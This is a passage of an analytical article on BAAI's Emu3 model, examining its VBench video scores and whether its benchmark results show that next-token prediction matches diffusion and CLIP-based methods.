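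It also matters who generates the test videos. The VBench team generated them for twelve of the thirteen baselines. A July 2026 copy of the leaderboard doesn't list Emu3 among the models the team evaluated, so Emu3's scores most likely come from BAAI's own test. The small version of Wan2.1, a later Chinese video model, scored 84.26 on videos generated by its developers and 83.31 on videos generated by the VBench team, a gap almost as large as Emu3's lead over Open-Sora 1.2.

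BAAI's test may also have differed slightly from the standard one, which uses five videos for each of 100 human-action prompts. Human-action scores should therefore be multiples of 0.2 percent, and all thirteen baselines' scores are, but Emu3's score of 77.71 is not. The most likely explanation is that BAAI used a different number of videos, which would probably matter little.

### How motion produced the lead over Open-Sora 1.2

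The preprint has scores for eleven of the sixteen dimensions. VBench's weights show how much each one contributed to Emu3's lead.

| Dimension | Emu3 | Open-Sora 1.2 | Effect on Emu3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree | 79.27 | 42.39 | +2.27 |
| Aesthetic quality | 59.64 | 56.85 | +0.34 |
| Motion smoothness | 98.93 | 98.50 | +0.18 |
| Object class | 86.17 | 82.22 | +0.09 |
| Background consistency | 97.69 | 97.61 | +0.01 |
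| Spatial relationship | 68.73 | 68.56 | 0.00 |
| Scene | 37.11 | 42.44 | −0.14 |
| Multiple objects | 44.64 | 51.83 | −0.16 |
| Subject consistency | 95.32 | 96.75 | −0.21 |
| Appearance style | 20.92 | 23.95 | −0.24 |
| Human action | 77.71 | 91.20 | −0.30 |
| The other five combined | – | – | −0.65 |
| Total | 80.96 | 79.76 | +1.20 |

(The effects are recalculations, and rounding leaves them 0.01 short of the total.)

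The five dimensions that BAAI left out still count toward the total. *Enhancing Autoregressive Video Generation via Representation Adversarial Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about VBench tables in general. In this comparison, the omitted dimensions must have lowered Emu3's total by about 0.65 points relative to Open-Sora 1.2, although it is impossible to tell from the total which of them were responsible.

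Dynamic degree alone gave Emu3 a 2.27-point advantage over Open-Sora 1.2, nearly twice its final lead. Emu3 lost a combined 0.84 points on human action, scenes, multiple objects and appearance style. If the two models had scored the same on dynamic degree, with all other scores unchanged, Emu3 would have finished about a point behind Open-Sora 1.2 and eleventh among the fourteen models.

This calculation is a little unfair to Emu3, because Huang and colleagues found that models with more motion tended to produce less consistent videos. If Emu3's videos had contained less motion, higher consistency scores would have offset part of the loss in its motion score.

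A later model, Open-Sora 2.0, gives a rough idea of how much the amount of motion affects a VBench total. Its developers submitted it twice in March 2025, with almost identical semantic scores. Dynamic degree was 20.74 in the first entry and 71.39 in the second, and the total rose from 81.71 to 84.34. The extra motion added 3.1 points to the total, while losses in subject consistency and smoothness took away only half a point. At the same rate, an Emu3 with less motion would recover less than 0.4 points and still trail Open-Sora 1.2.

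Leaving out dynamic degree wouldn't produce a better ranking, though. Gen-2 would come first, even though four fifths of its videos were static by VBench's measure. Huang and colleagues added the dimension to prevent static videos from ranking that well. Its prompts describe moving subjects such as animals and vehicles, so a video in which they stay still doesn't match the prompt, and Emu3 deserves credit for making them move.

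Dynamic degree doesn't measure the quality of motion. Each video either passes the threshold or doesn't, and motion beyond the threshold doesn't raise the score. Camera movement can count as well as subject movement. RAFT also can't distinguish a dog running, as the prompt requested, from one sliding across the grass. HiGen, an older diffusion model, scored 99.17 on dynamic degree but only 77.34 overall, with some of the leaderboard's worst consistency and flickering scores.

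Emu3's training data probably explain much of its score. BAAI used RAFT, the same network VBench uses, to discard training clips with too little or too much motion, and filtered motion more strictly for the final fine-tuning. It also filtered clips with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which VBench uses to score aesthetic quality. Emu3 still came only ninth on aesthetic quality, so filtering with the benchmark's own measure didn't guarantee a high score. Such filters are normal practice, and BAAI adapted its procedure from the one used for Stable Video Diffusion, an earlier diffusion model.

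### Short prompts and Emu3's weakest scores

Emu3's failures on actions and scenes may partly come from VBench's short prompts. BAAI made the same argument about image generation and also reported image results with rewritten prompts, but the preprint does not mention rewriting prompts for video.

In February 2026, the VBench team tested the diffusion model Wan2.2 on both original prompts and versions rewritten by the language model Qwen. The comparison, on VBench's leaderboard, suggests how much rewriting prompts could matter.

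| | Human action | Scene | Semantic score | Dynamic degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2, original prompts | 83.4 | 34.38 | 72.92 | 68.24 | 82.61 |
| Wan2.2, rewritten prompts | 96.4 | 56.80 | 79.50 | 61.02 | 84.23 |
| Emu3 | 77.71 | 37.11 | – | 79.27 | 80.96 |

Without prompt rewriting, Wan2.2 had much the same weaknesses as Emu3, and rewriting removed most of them. If Emu3 had gained the same 1.6 points, it would have finished narrowly ahead of Gen-3. It might not have gained as much, though, because it may be worse than Wan2.2 at showing an action even when the prompt describes it fully. Open-Sora 1.2 might also have gained from rewriting.

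BAAI compared Emu3 with a CogVideoX-5B entry that the leaderboard marks as "prompt-optimized". Prompt optimization may account for some of CogVideoX-5B's near-perfect human-action score of 99.4, and it makes the 0.65-point gap between the two models hard to interpret.

### Stabilization and super-resolution

BAAI's stabilization model makes a finished clip steadier from frame to frame. BAAI built the model on the temporal VAE of Stable Video Diffusion. A VAE, or variational autoencoder, compresses data and restores it, and a temporal VAE does so across several frames at once. To train the model, BAAI passed real videos through Emu3's vision tokenizer, which loses some detail, and taught the model to reconstruct the originals from the results.

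The second network enlarges the steadied clip by a factor of four and fills in detail. BAAI trained it on small crops from videos larger than 1024 × 1024 pixels.

These networks sharpen the video without changing what happens in it. The main network has already determined the objects, their positions and their movements by predicting tokens. The VAE comes from Stable Video Diffusion, but it isn't the part of that system that removes noise. Emu3 can therefore still be called a video generator without a diffusion process.

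The claim that the finished videos came from next-token prediction alone is harder to support. In the preprint, BAAI criticizes VideoPoet, an earlier Google video model that also predicts tokens, for relying on a "two-stage generate-and-refine framework" and a separate text encoder. Emu3 has no separate text encoder, but it also generates a clip and then refines it with two more networks. By BAAI's standard, the claim fits the main network better than the full system scored on VBench.

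The preprint has no VBench scores for the unprocessed videos, so the effect of the two networks is unknown. They would mostly have affected flickering, smoothness and image quality, which belong to the group with 80 percent of the weight in the total score. The total is especially sensitive to motion smoothness because VBench uses a narrow fixed scale for it. A gain of 2.8 points in motion smoothness would be enough to explain Emu3's entire lead over Open-Sora 1.2.

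Two other models suggest a smaller effect. Vchitect-2.0, a diffusion model, scored 82.24 with an enhancement network called VEnhancer, and VBench lists its 2-billion-parameter version without that label at 81.57. For LaVie, a network that inserts extra frames raised motion smoothness by 1.4 points but the total by only 0.03, because other scores fell. If Emu3's stabilizer added a similar amount, Emu3 would still be ahead of Open-Sora 1.2 without it. The stabilizer may have helped more, since BAAI trained it specifically to repair damage caused by the tokenizer.

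In the preprint, BAAI doesn't report applying either network to the baselines. Latent diffusion models also have decoders, but those correspond to the decoder in Emu3's tokenizer, not to an extra repair stage. The makers of commercial systems such as Kling and Gen-3 could be enlarging or cleaning up their videos without saying so.

T2V-Turbo's developers trained it with feedback from reward models that scored its videos (*T2V-Turbo*, 2024). The version in BAAI's table was built from VideoCrafter-2.0 and outscored that model by 0.57 points, while needing only four generation steps. BAAI's preference tuning for Emu3 used human ratings instead, and the preprint describes it only for images.

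### Extending a video

Emu3 can also continue an existing clip. BAAI gives it two seconds of video as tokens, and it predicts the tokens for the next two seconds. It needs no special training for this because it already learned to continue sequences. The software can then feed the new frames back in and repeat.

BAAI reports extending two-second clips by eight seconds. It says that Emu3's videos can be "infinitely extended". The procedure can be repeated indefinitely, but that doesn't show how long the results stay good. At 512 × 512 pixels, ten seconds of video takes 245,760 tokens, nearly twice the model's context limit of 131,072. Near the end of such a clip, Emu3 would no longer have the original two seconds in its context and would have to rely on frames it had generated, so errors could accumulate.

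The preprint shows video extension only through examples, which include people, animals and 3D animation. It gives no scores, comparison with a diffusion model or count of failed attempts. BAAI calls the ability "future prediction", but the examples show only that the continuations look plausible, which is an easier standard than matching what really happened next. Researchers can now score longer clips with VBench-Long, a version of the VBench benchmark.

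### VBench scores and human preferences

There is good evidence that VBench's scores on individual dimensions agree with human judgment, but much weaker evidence that its total score does. Huang and colleagues showed people pairs of videos made from the same prompt and asked which was better on a single dimension. They then calculated how often each model won in the human judgments and in VBench's scores. The two sets of win rates correlated closely on all sixteen dimensions.

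However, each of those correlations is based on only four early models: LaVie, ModelScope, VideoCrafter and CogVideo. Two of them are at the bottom of BAAI's table. Agreement on whether these models differ in smoothness is weak evidence about small differences between much better generators.

People in the experiment also weren't asked which video they preferred overall. They and RAFT tend to agree on which model's videos have more motion, but this doesn't show that people would accept 13 fewer points on human action for 37 more on dynamic degree, which is roughly how Emu3 differs from Open-Sora 1.2. VBench's designers chose the weights for these dimensions, and the paper's human ratings don't test them.

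VBench's developers have since acknowledged other limits. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original benchmark as measuring "superficial faithfulness", or whether a video looks convincing, and says that many of its dimensions are close to saturation. The new benchmark has eighteen dimensions, including physics, human anatomy, complex plots and whether actions have the right consequences. Failures include a person biting into food that stays whole, and a person whose legs move but who doesn't get anywhere. The original VBench could easily count the second video as dynamic.

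Zheng and colleagues tested four newer diffusion models and again found close agreement between the automatic scores and people's choices on each dimension.

| Model | Motion has the right consequences | Changes an object as instructed | Follows a complex plot | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 1.6 | 38.5 | 19.4 | 11.8 | 65.6 |
| Sora | 34.5 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 62.2 |
| HunyuanVideo | 34.5 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 76.1 |
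| CogVideoX-1.5 | 33.9 | 24.2 | 12.4 | 80.8 |

On the original VBench, Sora scored about two points higher than CogVideoX-1.5. On VBench-2.0, CogVideoX-1.5 beat Sora on nine of the eighteen dimensions, including mechanics, though it had a prompt rewriter that Sora lacked. A lead of one or two points on VBench therefore doesn't reliably hold on harder tests.

Zheng and colleagues didn't test Emu3. BAAI's human evaluation covered only still images, so the preprint contains no direct evidence of whether people prefer Emu3's videos or Open-Sora 1.2's.

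### Video generators in late 2026

Video models have improved a lot since BAAI's comparison. In the July 2026 copy of VBench's leaderboard, about 40 of roughly 70 entries have a higher total score than Emu3, which has 80.96. The open-source model IPOW leads with 88.26, and Google's Veo 3 has 85.06.

Veo 3 scored lower than Emu3 on dynamic degree, 72.43 to 79.27, so motion doesn't explain its four-point lead. Progress since 2024 has been largest in the areas where Emu3 was weak. Veo 3 scored 99.4 to Emu3's 77.7 on human action, 82.2 to 44.6 on multiple objects, and 57.4 to 37.1 on scenes.

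The leaderboard shows that Emu3 is far behind, but it does not establish which commercial generator is best at the end of 2026. All seven entries above Veo 3 have a dynamic degree of more than 90, and their developers generated the test videos themselves. Veo 3 has the highest total among the models whose videos came from the VBench team. The newest entry dates from February 2026, and the listed versions of Sora, Veo and Kling are all from 2025 or earlier.

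Researchers still use VBench to compare versions of the same model. In November 2026, *NOVA* tested its method for speeding up generation on five video diffusion models: HunyuanVideo, Wan2.1, Wan2.2, LingBot and LongCat-Video. Generating video in sequence has also become an active field. Many of the newer "autoregressive" systems, including CausVid, which scored 84.27 on VBench, generate video in sequence as Emu3 does, but they use diffusion to produce each piece instead of predicting tokens from a fixed list.

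## Do the scores show that next-token prediction matches specialized methods?

Emu3's scores show that next-token prediction can produce a model within the range of specialized ones. They don't show that the method does as well as diffusion or a pretrained image encoder when each gets the same data and computation. Getting from the scores to that stronger claim takes three premises:

1. Emu3 scores about as well as specialized models.
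2. BAAI trained it only by next-token prediction.
3. The comparison was fair enough to credit the method for the scores.

If all three premises hold, next-token prediction matches specialized methods. The *Emu3* preprint doesn't lay the argument out this way, but it ends by calling next-token prediction "not only viable but also advantageous" for building general multimodal AI. Scores in the same range as those of specialized models are enough to show that it is viable, but showing that it is advantageous also requires a fair comparison, which is the weakest of the three premises.

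### Who measured the scores

Emu3 scored about as well as the baselines BAAI chose, though not as well as the best models of September 2024. But BAAI produced nearly all of Emu3's scores itself.

Later papers often list Emu3 in their tables, but the scores aren't always independent measurements. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Flow*, repeat BAAI's scores, which they describe as published results. They give Emu3 0.54 on GenEval and 80.60 on DPG-Bench, exactly the preprint's figures, and their scores for position and color attribution are also identical to BAAI's.

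Several teams that ran their own tests, including those behind GenEval 2, MMMU-Pro and VBench, left Emu3 out.

This isn't a reason to think the scores are wrong. BAAI released the weights, so others could easily expose a badly inflated score, and the preprint includes unfavorable results, such as Emu3's FID. But a lead of one or two points can depend on a laboratory's settings, and only testing both models the same way can rule that out.

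The robot-control result on CALVIN has a similar weakness. It comes from accounts of the *Nature* article, and the preprint contains no such test. If the result holds up, it shows that the method extends to another kind of task, but not that it is as good as its rivals given equal resources.

### How much of Emu3 is next-token prediction

The second premise is true of the main network's pretraining but less true of the complete system, because the preference-tuned version was trained with an additional loss and the videos went through two more networks after generation.

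The bigger exception is the vision tokenizer. According to the *Emu3* preprint, BAAI trained it with four losses, none of which involves predicting the next token. One penalizes differences in pixel values between the original and restored pictures. A perceptual loss compares the two pictures as another image network represents them. The GAN loss comes from a network that learns to tell real pictures from restored ones, which pushes the tokenizer toward sharp, realistic detail. The last, commitment loss, keeps the tokenizer's internal values close to entries in its list. These losses determined what each token looks like, and Emu3 learned which token to put where through next-token prediction.

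BAAI can fairly reply that SDXL also uses a separate network to compress and restore pictures, so the tokenizer gave Emu3 nothing that its main rival lacked. This is enough to defend the premise for image generation. "All you need" is still an exaggeration, but it would be equally wrong to say that diffusion is all SDXL needs.

The premise is stronger for image understanding. LLaVA-1.6 started with an encoder that could already match pictures with text. Emu3's tokenizer had only learned to reconstruct pictures, so its main network had to learn the connection between words and images through next-token prediction on captions and pictures.

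### What differed besides the method

| Model | Parameters | Main parts that were already trained |
|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 8 billion | Vision tokenizer |
| SDXL | 2.6 billion | CLIP text encoder, image compressor |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 7.1 billion | CLIP image encoder, Vicuna language model |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | 1.1 billion | Image model from the PixArt series |

(SDXL's figure, from Tao and colleagues, is for the network that removes noise.)

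Emu3 is about three times the size of SDXL and seven times the size of Open-Sora 1.2, so size could explain some of its results in image and video generation. The comparison with LLaVA-1.6 is fairer because the two models are close in size. The preprint's account of training omits the number of tokens BAAI used and the amount of computation, so readers can't judge how efficiently next-token prediction reached these scores.

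Training data can change scores by more than any of the gaps between Emu3 and its baselines. In one experiment, Tao and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture, size, training method and total of 155 billion tokens. One network trained on 150 billion tokens from a broad mixture of text, captions and images, and used the rest for the tasks it would be tested on. The other trained only on data for those tasks. The first scored 0.821 on GenEval and the second 0.527. On MMBench, a test of image understanding, the scores were 67.2 and 36.0. Emu3 and SDXL were 0.01 apart on GenEval's original prompts, and their training data differed in many ways, so that gap is almost no evidence about their methods.

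The dense captions derived from GPT-4V are the most important known difference in data. They probably helped Emu3 most on the long prompts of DPG-Bench, where it had its best result against SDXL. This advantage doesn't depend on next-token prediction, because a diffusion model could learn from the same captions. OpenAI had already used better captions to improve DALL-E 3, which the preprint classes as a diffusion model.

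BAAI also used other pretrained models to choose the pictures. It dropped images smaller than 512 × 512 pixels and scored the rest with the LAION aesthetic predictor. It kept images that scored below 5.5 only if they had little text and more than one color. For the final fine-tuning on images, BAAI averaged the LAION score with scores from HPSv2.1 and MPS, which predict which images people prefer. All three scoring models are built on CLIP, so the preprint's description of Emu3 as "dispensing with diffusion and CLIP entirely" is true of the finished model but not of how BAAI selected its training data.

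On top of this, Emu3 had newer question-answer data than LLaVA-1.6, and BAAI rewrote GenEval's prompts for Emu3 but not for SDXL.

### What Emu3 did without

BAAI's best reply is that other differences put Emu3 at a disadvantage. Emu3 had no pretrained language model and no CLIP encoder, yet it tied with LLaVA-1.6, which had both. Tao and colleagues estimate that LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same language model as LLaVA-1.6-7B, benefited from about 2 trillion tokens of earlier training. SDXL's text encoder had also already been trained on an enormous number of captions. If Emu3 kept up with these models despite being trained from scratch, its method may be better than the scores suggest.

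Emu3 is also more informative as an experiment because it was trained from scratch. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this area of research "rife with confounding variables". Their main complaint, which doesn't apply to Emu3, is that most developers start from a pretrained language model, making it hard to tell what the model learned from pictures and what it had already learned from text.

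It is harder to say how much Emu3 lost by not starting from a pretrained language model. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study, compared models trained from scratch with models that started from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The models trained from scratch caught up at predicting image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of text and images, but catching up on plain text and on documents that mix text with images could take as many as a trillion. A long enough training run can therefore make up for starting from scratch, but BAAI didn't say how long Emu3's was.

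Starting from a language model may also be less useful than it seems. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), another Meta study, trained each model on a trillion tokens and varied how much text came before the first images. Most visual scores fell steadily as the text-only phase grew longer. But because the total was fixed, models that started on images later also trained on fewer visual tokens, about 100 billion in the most extreme case, compared with 500 billion for the model that had images from the beginning. That difference could explain part of the decline.

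The researchers therefore ran a second experiment that gave every model the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after its text-only phase. The longer the text-only phase, the less active the image-processing layers were and the less attention the model gave to image tokens, an effect the researchers call "vision laziness". This makes their explanation more plausible, though a less active layer isn't necessarily less accurate.

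Emu3 has another handicap unrelated to next-token prediction, which is that it uses the same weights for text and image tokens throughout its main network. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that a network with this design did worse on both text and images than networks trained on only one of them. When the researchers gave each kind of token its own feed-forward layers, the parts of a Transformer that process each token individually, the combined network became better at both. That test used very simple text and images of plain backgrounds, but Tong and colleagues found that separate layers also helped with ordinary data. Emu3 might have scored higher with separate layers and the same training method.

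BAAI is right that the comparison didn't only favor Emu3. But nobody has measured how large Emu3's advantages and handicaps were, so we can't assume they cancel out.

### Image tokens against diffusion in a matched test

The preprint has no matched comparison, and it is unclear from press accounts of the *Nature* article whether BAAI added one. Geopolitechs, for example, writes only that the study suggests next-token prediction may provide a "unifying framework".

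Such tests are rare partly because training every competing model from scratch is expensive. Han Junlin, who worked on *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, says in NetEase's interview *对话Meta韩俊霖* (2026) that getting a few hundred processors is usually no problem at Meta, but using even four at Oxford is a headache.

Tao and colleagues ran the closest available test of Emu3's approach. They compared it with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In flow matching, an image is a set of continuous numbers, x, which the software mixes with random noise, ε:

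z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

The value of t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image. The network takes the mixture z as input and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the image, x − ε. To generate a new image, it starts with noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction it predicts.

Tao and colleagues trained three models with about 1.63 billion parameters each, differing by at most 25,536 parameters. All three used the same data and training schedule, with 50 billion tokens of pretraining and 5 billion of fine-tuning. The first model predicted text and image tokens one after another, as Emu3 does. They call it "Chameleon-style", after Chameleon, an earlier next-token model. The second was a hybrid that used next-token prediction for text and flow matching for images. The third, their own design, used flow matching for both.

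| Model | GenEval | GQA | VQAv2 | MMBench | SEEDBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction for text and images | 0.37 | 45.8 | 56.4 | 38.4 | 42.4 |
| Hybrid | 0.67 | 52.8 | 68.5 | 33.7 | 31.3 |
| Flow matching for text and images | 0.71 | 55.6 | 69.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 |

Next-token prediction lost badly in image generation. In image understanding, it beat the hybrid on two of the four benchmarks, MMBench and SEEDBench, but trailed the full flow-matching model on all four.

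This is the best evidence against the claim that next-token prediction matches diffusion, but the models also received their images in different forms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The next-token model used a tokenizer with 16,384 entries and turned each image into 576 tokens, or about one kilobyte, compared with 7.7 kilobytes for a 512 × 512 image in Emu3. The other two models used SigLIP 2, a pretrained encoder in the same family as CLIP, to represent each image as nearly 295,000 continuous numbers. The researchers left the tokenizer and encoder out of the parameter count.

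The next-token model and the hybrid both write their answers by next-token prediction, yet the hybrid scored 12 points higher on VQAv2. The gap must therefore come from the form of the image input or from how the two models learned to generate images.

Other experiments suggest that the way images were represented explains much of the difference. Tao and colleagues kept flow matching in a smaller model but replaced SigLIP 2 with the kind of image compressor that diffusion models normally use. The model got worse at both generating and captioning images. Tong and colleagues found the same in separate models trained from scratch. An encoder trained to capture the meaning of images seems to help regardless of the training method.

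The matched test is therefore stronger evidence against Emu3's kind of tokenizer than against next-token prediction. Like the tokenizer in the test, Emu3's was trained only to reconstruct images, although it keeps much more detail. The test's models were small and trained briefly, so the gap might shrink with more training. A cleaner experiment would give both methods the same pretrained encoder and change only whether its output becomes tokens from a list or stays continuous.

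*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* included a version with image tokens from a list. Training on text and images together helped that version, as it helped the three that represented images continuously. But the researchers were testing whether the benefit of joint training depends on how a model represents images, and they didn't rank the versions by the quality of their pictures.

### Training with and without an image encoder

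The matched evidence on image encoders is much more favorable to BAAI. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models to compare a design that passed images through an encoder before the main network with one that fed image patches almost directly into the main network. They trained every part of both designs from scratch, so the encoder had no advantage from earlier training.

The two designs improved with computation at nearly the same rate. If C is the amount of computation and L is the error in predicting held-out data, then

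L ∝ C^(−0.049)

for both of them, which means that ten times the computation lowers the error by about 11 percent. The models without an encoder did slightly better at small sizes, used less memory and trained faster. After fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters, they averaged 47.6 on five question-answering benchmarks, and the models with an encoder averaged 46.8.

These results support BAAI's view that a separate image encoder isn't inherently necessary. They also suggest that CLIP helped LLaVA-1.6 mainly because it was already trained, not because it was a separate component. Developers who can download CLIP for free still have good reason to use it.

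The Apple study supports leaving out the encoder. However, its models took in image patches as continuous numbers, without converting them to tokens from a fixed list, and produced only text. The study therefore gives no evidence about Emu3's use of image tokens or about learning to generate images with the same network.

### Generation speed

None of the benchmark scores measure speed, which is a serious weakness of pure next-token prediction. Emu3 has to run once for every token, so it takes 4,096 sequential steps to generate a 512 × 512 image and 122,880 for a five-second video.

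The flow-matching models need far fewer steps. Tao and colleagues used 64 and Tong and colleagues used 25. Each step processes the entire picture, so the total computation falls by much less than the number of steps. But modern processors can work on all the patches of a picture at once, whereas Emu3 has to finish each patch before starting the next.

BAAI addressed this in Emu3.5, where Cui and colleagues first reduced the number of tokens per image. The new tokenizer shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 16 instead of 8, so a 512 × 512 image takes 1,024 tokens, a quarter as many as before. To make up for the coarser grid, they increased the number of distinct tokens from 32,768 to 131,072.

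Cui and colleagues then changed how the model generates images, using Discrete Diffusion Adaptation (DiDA). After ordinary training, they briefly train the model to predict all of an image's tokens in parallel, using context from every side of each token. The model still generates text one token at a time. They report that DiDA makes image generation about twenty times faster without lowering quality. The extra training used a few billion tokens, compared with about 13 trillion for pretraining.

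DiDA is evidence for next-token prediction as a training method, since Emu3.5 kept the abilities it learned this way after being converted to diffusion. It is weaker evidence for using next-token prediction to generate images, because the fast version of Emu3.5 generates them with discrete diffusion, which works on tokens from a fixed list.

### Emu3.5 and other later unified models

Emu3.5 is BAAI's strongest evidence that its approach can keep improving. Cui and colleagues report that the model is comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at generating and editing images, and better at rendering text. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is a much stronger rival than SDXL was in 2024. They also report that the model's error on unfamiliar kinds of multimodal data kept falling during pretraining, which suggests that more training would have helped.

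As evidence about next-token prediction, this comparison has the same problem as the earlier ones. Emu3.5 has 34.1 billion parameters, more than four times as many as Emu3, and its pretraining data came mostly from 63 million internet videos, with frames and transcripts in sequence. It was then trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, which uses scores given to the model's attempts at a task. Any of these differences could account for the improvement. Google also hasn't published the size or training data of its model.

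BAAI also brought back some of what Emu3 had left out. The researchers trained the new tokenizer to imitate the internal features of SigLIP, so that its tokens would carry more meaning. This fits the matched experiments, in which encoders of that family helped with both understanding and generation. They also added an optional diffusion decoder that turns the tokens into an image at twice the usual resolution, with better faces and lettering. For continuous video, Emu3.5 generates keyframes and a diffusion model fills in the rest. Emu3.5 still relies mainly on next-token prediction, but it no longer supports the claim that a model can do entirely without diffusion and CLIP-like encoders.

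Other developers changed the central method. NextFlow, a unified model from early 2026, uses next-token prediction for text but generates a picture from coarse to fine, predicting all the tokens at each level of detail together. It keeps Emu3's idea of a shared list of symbols but drops the patch-by-patch order, which isn't natural for pictures.

The original Show-o used image tokens from a list, but Show-o2 uses flow matching for images and next-token prediction only for text. Tao and colleagues include Show-o2 in their tables, along with MF-1, the full-scale version of their own flow-matching model.

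| Model | Parameters | POPE | MMBench | GQA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 8 billion | 85.2 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 0.54 |
| Show-o2 | 1.5 billion | 83.0 | 67.4 | 60.0 | – |
| MF-1 | 1.6 billion | 86.1 | 67.2 | 58.3 | 0.82 |

(Emu3's scores are BAAI's own.)

With about a fifth of Emu3's parameters, both smaller models score close to it on POPE and GQA and well above it on MMBench. These comparisons aren't matched either. Show-o2 inherited about 18 trillion tokens of earlier training, mostly through its language model. MF-1 was trained from scratch on only 150 billion tokens, but it relied on two pretrained encoders, and its fine-tuning data included images made by DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o. The scores show that a unified model doesn't have to rely on pure next-token prediction, which is probably not the most efficient method at this size.

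Researchers still disagree about whether to keep image tokens. *From Tokens to Trajectories* (2026) argues that different textures and shading can map to the same token, so the model can't reproduce them exactly. It describes how to convert a trained token-based model into one that generates continuous images by flow matching, without retraining the main network. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) instead treats the loss of meaning as a problem that better tokenizers can reduce. It cites two 2026 token-based models, LongCat-Next and UniAR, as signs that the approach is promising.

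Benchmarks don't measure the clearest practical advantage of image tokens, which is that software made for training language models can process them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes the open model of that name, explains that this software can handle a tokenized picture like text in an unfamiliar language. The model's developers could use the software almost unchanged, which supports BAAI's argument that the method is simple. But they use image tokens for a narrower purpose than BAAI did. From the second stage of training onward, Apertus 1.5 takes in image tokens but learns to predict only text.
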